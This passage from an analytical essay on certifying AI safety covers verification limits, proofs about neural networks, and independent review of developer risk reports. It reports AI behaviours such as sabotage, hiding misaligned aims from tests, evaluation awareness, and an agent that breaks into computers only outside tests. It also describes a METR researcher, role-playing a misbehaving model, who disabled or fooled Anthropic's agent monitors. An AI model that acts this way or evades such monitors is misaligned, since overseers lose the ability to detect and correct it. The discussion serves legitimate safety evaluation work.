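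A sound verifier passes only programs that have the property it checks for, so a pass settles whether a program has it, whatever anyone believed beforehand. No test or probe can do that. But soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since one that refuses every program is also sound. A sound verifier's usefulness depends on how many programs with the property it passes. Programmers can often rewrite a refused program in a form the verifier can handle, so false refusals are a much smaller problem for ordinary software than for a language model that took months to train.

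### Rice's theorem

In general, nobody can build a perfect verifier, one that passes every program with the property and rejects every program without it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If we had a perfect verifier for the rule about forbidden connections, we could use it to do just that. For any program X, we could write a new program that simulates X without giving it network access and then, if X stops, connects to a forbidden computer. The new program would break the rule exactly when X stops, so the verifier's result would tell us whether X stops, which Turing showed is impossible to determine for every X.

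In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Almost anything we would want to know about an AI's behaviour is a property of this kind.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, as we just did for the barrier, or building a sound verifier that sometimes rejects safe programs. Such a verifier can check a property of the program's text, for example whether every connection comes directly under a check of the list. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text, and this one guarantees the behaviour we care about. Engineers can also write programs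 in a form the verifier accepts. A certifier has only one system to judge, so the lack of a method for all possible systems isn't a reason to give up on proof.

### Safe, trusted and general

Two recent papers claim more specific limits for general AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define these three terms unusually, so the result may be less bad for certification than it sounds. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

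The proof uses a program that consults the AI about itself. Call the AI A. The program asks A whether the program will stop. If A replies that it will, the program runs forever. If A gives any other reply, the program stops at once. A safe A can't reply that the program will stop, because the reply would make itself false. So A has to give some other reply, and the program does stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer. A human has therefore solved a problem that A can't solve, and by definition A isn't generally intelligent. (This version assumes that A always replies and gives the same reply each time. The full proof drops both assumptions.)

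The theorem is correct, but it is about truthfulness. Under its definition, an AI that gave accurate instructions for making nerve gas would be "safe", and a single mistake in a child's arithmetic homework would make an AI unsafe. The published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* by Panigrahy and Sharan, replaces "safety" with "accuracy", which is much clearer. Their definition of general intelligence is also very demanding, since one unsolved puzzle disqualifies a system that can do everything else.

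The human's advantage comes from assuming that A is accurate, a premise A can't use. A can prove that the program stops if A is accurate. The human who trusts A concludes that the program stops, but that conclusion may be false if the trust is mistaken. A certifier wouldn't refuse an AI for answering "don't know" to a puzzle built around its own answer, so the theorem has little bearing on whether anyone can certify an AI as harmless.

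This result matters more for an AI that acts as the verifier. The published version extends it to checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, and Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call the AI itself may not be far-fetched once such systems have general abilities. The coding agent might run the company's verifier on its own plans to see which ones would pass. An accurate verifier would have to refuse to answer about some such programs, even though they were harmless. Retraining the verifier to handle one of these programs doesn't help for long, since someone can write another around the retrained version. The published version also allows the AI to state probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.25, but the AI must still always decline to answer about some program that stops at least 99% of the time. These are worst cases, though, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that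 an accurate, trusted system might solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### Guarantees for a system that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, goes further and argues that only a narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. The paper starts from Rice's theorem and adds that even finite systems can take too long to check in practice. It concludes that no verifier of a sufficiently expressive AI can be sound, complete (passing every safe system) and fast all at once. This is a fair summary of the difficulty, and a certifier can respond by giving up completeness and rejecting some safe systems.

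The more ambitious argument is about self-modification, which Gumbau Mezquita represents as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The main theorem is that for certain "disruptive" rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether applying the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. As a corollary, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, given that the current one is.

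The corollary doesn't follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is safe if it produces an answer for every input, and the rule turns each program into one that produces an answer for input 0 at most. No successor is ever safe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we can immediately say that the next one won't be. No algorithm can decide here whether the current version is safe, but the corollary assumes that we already know this.

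The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the successor is safe only if a certain calculation inside the current program eventually stops. Then no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor is safe, even if all the current versions are safe. Some kinds of self-modification are therefore unpredictable in this way, but a developer can choose which kinds to allow.

Gumbau Mezquita defines a system as general only while it keeps changing what it computes, without restriction. Under this definition, a model with fixed weights would count as narrow even if it could do every human job. The coding company's certificate covers version 4.2 with fixed weights, and the company can treat the agent's notes as part of its input, so the theorem about self-modification doesn't apply to that version.

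Even a system that rewrites itself could keep a guarantee if it had to prove each change safe before making it. The agent would write a new version and a proof that the version meets the specification, and a fixed checker would block any version whose proof failed. If the first version meets the specification, so do all later ones, by the same reasoning as for the barrier's requests. This would address Yudkowsky's worry about a million rewrites, as long as the specification captured the system's goals. Gumbau Mezquita considers this approach and objects that the system would have to forgo safe changes whose proofs were too complex. That is a real loss, but sound verifiers usually have this limitation.

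The agent must not be able to alter the checker. If it could replace the checker with a better one, it would first have to prove the new one trustworthy. This is difficult because, as Gödel showed, a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising one AI with another requires an endless series of supervisors, because an adequate supervisor has to be as powerful as the system it supervises. This doesn't apply to proofs, because checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one can take great ingenuity. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, that is only 300 lines long. That is short enough for several people to read, and they don't need to be cleverer than whatever wrote the proof.

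Another of the paper's theorems is that, for any verifier that watches a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. This is true, and the agent that breaks into computers only outside tests is an example. But Gumbau Mezquita also claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time must work by watching behaviour on a finite set of inputs. Our proof about the barrier is a counterexample, because it covered every address without running the program.

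### What people have proved about neural networks

The barrier was easy to verify because a programmer had put its one dangerous line behind a check. Nobody designs a language model's weights that way. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that provably safe AI systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily.

Researchers can still prove some things about a network. A common method tracks ranges of values instead of single inputs. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the verifier computes the range of each neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the next layer's, and so on to the output. The final range contains every possible output, but it is often too wide. Suppose two neurons each copy the same input and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks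 only each neuron's range will compute an output range of −1 to 1. If the specification requires an output below 0.5, the verifier will fail to certify the network even though it meets the specification. This excess width tends to grow from layer to layer, so large networks are more likely to fail certification. More careful methods track how neurons depend on one another, but they take much more computation.

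Most work of this kind has gone into certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to a picture won't change the label a network gives it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter obtained one of the best-known results on large pictures in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. They calculated a limit on how far a small change to the picture can shift that vote. For 49% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they certified that the classifier gave the right label and would keep giving it under any change smaller than 0.5 in ℓ2 norm.

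The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.5 alters each value by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which no one could see. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because it rests on a sample of noisy copies. It is impressive for a network with millions of weights, but it covers a modest property, and there is no similar way to say how far a request to the coding agent can change before it becomes a different request.

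A language model's safety depends on what it does with all sorts of inputs, not just those close to a known example. Gross and colleagues made a start on proving claims about all of a model's inputs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right. One way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every possible list. This is manageable for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, because there are about 16.8 million of them, but not for prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

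Gross and colleagues therefore used explanations of how the networks worked to write shorter proofs. They tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. Such proofs give interpretability researchers a much stricter test than whether an explanation sounds convincing, because the bound must hold in the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. The method is hard to extend because small, patternless errors in the network added up and weakened the bounds, even on this toy task.

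Newer work often trains a second network to supply a certificate, which is an object whose existence implies that a system has some property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns an energy-like number to each state of a system. If the number always falls until the system reaches rest, the system is stable. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that learning such a function may be feasible when writing one by hand is hopeless, and that checking it is much easier than finding it. Ammann's example is a network that controls a power grid, for which an ordinary proof of stability may be infeasible. "Stable" has a precise meaning for a grid, but nobody has an equally precise definition of "has the intended aims" for a language model.

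### World model, specification and verifier

One way around this is to prove something about an AI's effects instead of its aims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general scheme for doing this, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that world model.

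Suppose a neural network controls the pump for a water tank that overflows at 100 litres. In the world model, the level changes only when the pump adds water, at most 5 litres a minute, or when people draw water out. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A simple program reads the level once a minute and, if it is 90 litres or more, switches the pump off for that minute, whatever the network outputs. If the level is below 90 litres, it can rise by at most 5 litres in the next minute, so it will stay below 95. If it is between 90 and 95, the pump is off and the level can't rise. So a tank that starts below 95 litres never overflows.

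This proof holds for any network, even one whose goal is to flood the building, so we don't have to know the network's goals or whether it can tell when it is being tested. But if the tank is outdoors and the world model leaves out rain, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct.

### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, call provable safety the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They propose that AI systems discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it is safe. Hardware makers would build chips that run only programs with such a proof. They imagine DNA synthesis machines and drones that work the same way.

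Their best argument is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's honesty. A scheming AI can lie about its aims, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem. As they put it, however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". But the AI can still look for a harmful action that satisfies the specification, and a very capable AI might be good at finding one. A more powerful AI therefore needs a better specification, even if the checker stays the same.

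Critics object that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified that certain bugs wouldn't make its landing software fail. They had not proved that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the atmosphere, the parachute and much else. Many of the dangers people fear from AI are far harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new strand of DNA can't harm anyone, you would need to predict what it does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell was close to the limit of what researchers could do.

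Defenders reply that nobody needs to demand such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach could instead be used to build a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. This seems right, and such a machine would be well worth having. But a list of known pathogens doesn't include one that an AI has just invented, and new weapons were among the main reasons for wanting a guarantee.

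A specification that looks simple can still fail to rule out the harm it is meant to prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. An agent that used a stolen password would satisfy this specification. They also report that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch without the right code would have been correct throughout those years, even though the code was easy to guess.

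Proof may well be the only path to a *guarantee*, if a guarantee means certainty. But there may be other ways to get adequate safety, and a proof may not cover the dangers that matter most. The coding company wants a risk below 1 in 1,000 per year, and it might achieve that by combining a proof about the barrier with weaker evidence about everything around it.

### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple tried to put the scheme into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically useful work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

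The programme has since narrowed its aims. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that Dalrymple had stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools, because he expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (January 2026) reported his warning that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time. In May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote that £18 million had moved from the training work to the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

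The programme's main goal is now to use AI to produce verified software, hardware and models, starting with cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. There is some reason to expect this to work. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components, such as the core of an operating system called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand took enormous effort, which AI may greatly reduce.

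This is a sensible retreat, but it limits what the programme can offer a certifier. A verified firewall would give the coding company a better barrier without showing that the agent behind it was safe.

### Where hope survives a correct proof

Ammann observes that as machines take over the work of proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Wishful thinking concentrates there too. A proof checker rejects invalid steps, but a hopeful certifier can easily choose a specification because it is convenient to prove, or make an unrealistic assumption about the environment, such as that it never rains.

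The company's certificate covers breaking into computers that the user has no right to enter, but the proof covers only which addresses the agent can connect to. The agent could connect only to listed addresses and still break into such a computer if a customer lists an address belonging to somebody else, or if a permitted computer passes the agent's connection on to a forbidden one. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach the network only through the barrier, and that the compiler and operating system work as their manuals describe.

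Assumptions like these do fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that ran across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. Code review and testing uncovered 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs arose because the proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. For instance, a proof may assume that a file is saved either completely or not at all, when a crash can leave it half written.

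The proofs were still useful. They had ruled out bugs in the most intricate parts of the systems, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code, so Fonseca and colleagues knew where to look. They then built a testing tool for those parts that could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An engineer who skipped such tests because the system was "verified" would have missed those bugs.

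A certifier can test a specification against deliberately flawed designs, much as researchers test interpretability tools with planted flaws. The company could write a version of the barrier that no sensible person would accept, such as one that relays connections through a permitted computer, and check whether it passes verification. If it does, the specification is too weak, and the company learns this without waiting for an accident. People who didn't write the specification should write some of the bad versions, since those who did will tend to think of dangers they have already covered.

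The certifier should also check that the assumptions can all be true together. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If one engineer assumes that the list is never empty and another assumes that it starts empty, the checker will accept a proof that the barrier is perfect and also a proof that it lets everything through. To rule this out, the company can describe one concrete situation in which every assumption holds. The assumptions may still be false on a customer's network, so the company should also monitor the ones it can observe while the agent is running.

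Some doubt about the proof's assumptions will remain. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that an assumption will fail during the year in a way that lets the agent reach forbidden computers. The certificate requires the risk of costly break-ins to be less than 1 in 1,000 per year. Even if the proof is flawless, the company would need evidence from outside the proof that the agent would exploit such a failure and cause a costly break-in less than one time in ten.

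## Who reviews the case, and on what terms

The coding company's staff have set a limit on the risk, dismissed doubts about the log reader and put the chance of a failed assumption at 1%. They may have been honest, but their company will make money if the agent gets its certificate, and because they built the agent together they are likely to overlook the same things. An outsider may notice what they missed. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, for example, found ten defeaters that DeepMind hadn't listed.

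A favourable review is evidence of safety only if the reviewer would probably have objected to a bad case, and an objection protects people only if it comes before release. Suppose the company's safety case contains a fatal flaw. The reviewer has an 80% chance of seeing the evidence of it, a 70% chance of then recognising the flaw, a 90% chance of being willing to report it, and a 50% chance of finishing before the company releases the agent. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the review would stop the release.

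A reviewer who recognised every flaw would still stop only 36% of bad releases. The other three figures set that limit, and they depend on the terms of the review. The company decides what the reviewer may see. The reviewer may hesitate to object if the company pays the fee, has other business to offer or can block publication. A review that starts after the release can't prevent it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

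The best evidence that such terms matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the other rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could be barred from auditing.

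*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. The researchers changed the terms in several ways at once for a randomly chosen half. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned more.

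The other plants kept the old system. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably weren't taking all the readings they reported. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might. The first two rows below come from Duflo and colleagues' results. If the rechecks were right, the other rows follow by arithmetic.

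| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, by recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, by audit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings over the limit that auditors passed | at least 65% | at least 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | at most 1.5 | at most 7 |

Under the old terms, the regulator could learn very little from a pass. Auditors reported 73% of their readings for one air pollutant as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

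Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new terms. The improvement therefore didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Anyone choosing a reviewer for an AI will want an honest one, and in Gujarat a firm's honesty depended on who paid it and who checked its work.

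The plants under the new terms also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from plants far above the limit, the ones the regulator punished most severely. It had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants in the year before the study. Honest reports probably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could act on them.

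The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would get more work, and without rechecks a plant could offset a generous fee with a bribe.

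Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. AI has the same basic conflict of interest, but the remedy would be harder to copy. An engineer can go back to the same chimney with the same instrument, whereas nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model has dangerous aims. As the nearest substitute, a regulator could add a few deliberately flawed models and some clean ones to those a reviewer examines, and reward the reviewer for telling them apart. Reviewers are also scarce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can examine the most capable AI models, and they need the developers' cooperation.

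### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluation group, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its own models pose little risk. Two of the reports were about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a security hole in software or spoil an AI safety experiment.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that evaluation awareness had distorted its alignment tests. Anthropic had also cited experiments in which auditors found planted flaws. METR replied that those flaws were so broad, common and easy to trigger that finding them showed little about whether Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle one.

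METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It again doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from these tests, but METR marked its view of that claim "Uncertain". It had seen minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

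METR doubted the tests but could accept the conclusion on other grounds. It thought Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much harm. With Opus 4.6, it also relied on several weeks of public use without a major incident, and wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. But Anthropic had already released the model by then, so that evidence couldn't have informed the decision to release it. It is also weak evidence about a model that hides its aims, which might behave well for weeks.

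The reviews caught things that a reader of the public reports couldn't have. Anthropic (2025) let METR see all the text it had removed from the public version of the first report. METR also sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. This matters because a penalised model may learn to leave such intentions out of its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

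METR still couldn't check everything. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had managed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

In the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also remove confidential details from METR's text or veto the text entirely. It didn't use the veto, and the only change in the March review was one passage that METR reworded to reveal less about training. METR was also free to announce that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if a veto had stopped its publication. METR hopes to limit the company's control to confidential details in future.

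Announcing the review is a good safeguard, especially when a developer hires several reviewers. A developer that can suppress unfavourable reviews is in the same position as a team that picks its headline test after seeing all the results.

Developers can also improve a report before the public sees the criticism. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but readers of the final version can't easily tell how well Anthropic had judged the risk on its own. In 2026, METR solved this problem by publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised reports.

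### A conclusion that was probably true but poorly supported

METR's third review covered the risk from automated research. An AI that could do research without people might greatly speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 because the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

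METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose crucial question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees would have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40% or zero, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

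Three employees answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's March review repeated that all five had changed their answers. METR learned only in correspondence for the later review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant issue, because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The other 15 participants had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

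Anthropic also questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. The coding company's team did the same when it looked for excuses for three bad test sessions and didn't examine the other 1,997. Some of the eleven employees who had answered "unlikely" might also have changed their minds if asked to reconsider. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction called it a main input for deciding whether to rule the capability in or out, and the key table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

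METR also raised the broader objection that even if an AI can't fully automate research, it might do everything except choose the overall direction, which could still speed up progress enormously. The survey would not have ruled that out, however well Anthropic had run it.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and, on that evidence alone, would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model doing so. Public use is better evidence here than it was for sabotage, because many customers would be eager to automate their research and would talk about it if they succeeded, whereas a model attempting sabotage would try not to be noticed.

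So Anthropic was probably right, but it hadn't shown this, because the same survey could have given the same result for a much more capable model. The procedure was defective even if Opus 4.6 was harmless, just as Clifford's shipowner would have been at fault even if his ship had arrived safely. The defect matters most for the next model, when the company may run a similar survey before anyone has evidence from months of public use.

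METR's labels can hide this difference. METR calls an issue "critical" only if the issue makes it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues because other evidence had persuaded it. METR acknowledges that without that evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have used the label. A certifier who looks only for critical issues will learn whether METR accepts the conclusion, but not whether the developer supported it. METR's tables are more useful because they rate the quality of the reasoning separately from METR's agreement. For the main claim, they list significant problems with the reasoning next to the word "Agree".

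### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next full risk report, published on 14 August 2026, seems to have had no outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its directors, can demand a review, but *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) both report that it had not.

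The August report corrects a serious mistake in the February one. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons had not worked on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report didn't cover these platforms, and Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low.

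METR had reviewed a different part of the February report, and stated that it hadn't examined the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, it might have missed the problem. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so a careful reader of the report would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, a reviewer would have needed to list every way of reaching the models and check whether the filters worked on each, which takes access to the company's systems, not just to an unredacted document.

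Anthropic did give that kind of access to one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. The model could search internal messages, documents and code, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After a 24-minute review, the model called the draft largely faithful but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident instead of describing it in general terms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair.

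This is a useful extra check, and few human reviewers could read so much so quickly. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose it and set its task. If Claude models shared a hidden flaw, a review by one of them would be a poor way to find it. The review opens with a statement of this conflict of interest.

Outsiders can also criticise the report using only the published text. For example, thezvi objects that Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and answers each one, which does little to rule out ways it didn't list. But thezvi found several of the report's other claims hard to judge from outside, and thinks the trust should request a review next time.

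### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can test its safeguards directly and learn things that a risk report wouldn't reveal. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors didn't cover the researcher's own notes. METR believes that if they had, they would have caught the plan almost immediately, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same.

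Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to bring in such "embedded evaluators". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first will be the consulting firm Accenture, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic intends to give evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could watch training and question staff. That should make them much more likely to see the evidence of a flaw.

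The financial terms are less promising. Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators says that anyone embedded in a laboratory to assess it should have no other major business dealings with it.

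Credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues mention in their background, provide some evidence for the letter's position. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Nobody assigned the agencies at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. It doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient, but a favourable verdict from Accenture should count for less than the same verdict from a reviewer with no business at stake.

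Working for free doesn't make a reviewer fully independent. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text. The assessment covered whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly excluded its alignment. An unpaid reviewer may also be unable to afford enough staff to do the job thoroughly. In Gujarat, auditors often skipped measurements when they were paid less than the measurements cost. It would be better for someone other than the developer to pay reviewers properly. Anthropic is discussing trials in which non-profits would use their own funds, and it acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled.

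OpenAI spread the work among four organisations in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have these tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one on alignment and one on monitoring. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward.)
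- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training.

Depending on the task, the four organisations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and earlier versions of a model, and talk to the staff responsible. This access is clearly better, and so is the timing, because some of the work happens during training, when OpenAI can still change the model. But because the work is divided, each organisation could do its own part well without anyone judging whether the whole case for a release is sound. ITPro does not mention any power to delay a release, or report who pays the organisations and whether OpenAI can block their reports.

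Goodfire's role is particularly mixed because it will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix faults, though it also plans to publish its findings. Developers need that kind of help, but a company that has helped repair a model can't independently judge whether the repair worked. A certifier should therefore want a different organisation to test the repair.

### Reviews that a developer can refuse

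All of these arrangements depend on the developers' consent. OpenAI presents its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord that several AI companies signed in September, but the accord is voluntary. A lawsuit doesn't need a developer's consent, but it usually comes too late. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, the 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" had already happened.

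California's new audit scheme, SB 813, is also voluntary. An audit can count in court, so a developer has a reason to want a favourable one. If the developer can also choose and pay the auditor, it has much the same incentives as a plant in Gujarat. The scheme's details will therefore matter more than how many developers take part.

A compulsory system could copy the Gujarat terms more closely. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public agency would assign each reviewer and set the fee. The reviewer would report to the agency and the developer at the same time, before the release. A second team would repeat part of the work, and the agency would sometimes substitute a model with a planted flaw. This would be slow and expensive, and more people would see the developers' secrets. With so few qualified reviewers, the agency might also send the same two or three organisations to every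 company. Even then, the system would stop developers from dropping a reviewer who finds too many problems.

The coding company can get some of these benefits without a law. It could ask its largest customers to choose the reviewer, and it could pay the whole fee before the work begins so that the verdict can't affect the payment. It could also announce the review at the start and give up any veto except over confidential details. It should wait for the verdict before promising anyone a release date, because a reviewer who raises a problem a week before an advertised launch will be under pressure to call it minor.

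## Deciding whether to certify, and when to withdraw

Suppose the outside reviewer finds no serious fault in the coding company's safety case, which puts the risk of a costly break-in at 1 in 10,000 per year. That is a tenth of the maximum the certificate allows. In deciding whether to sign, the chief executive has to allow for the chance that the argument behind that figure is wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

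Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to do this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about unlikely but enormous disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Their formula is

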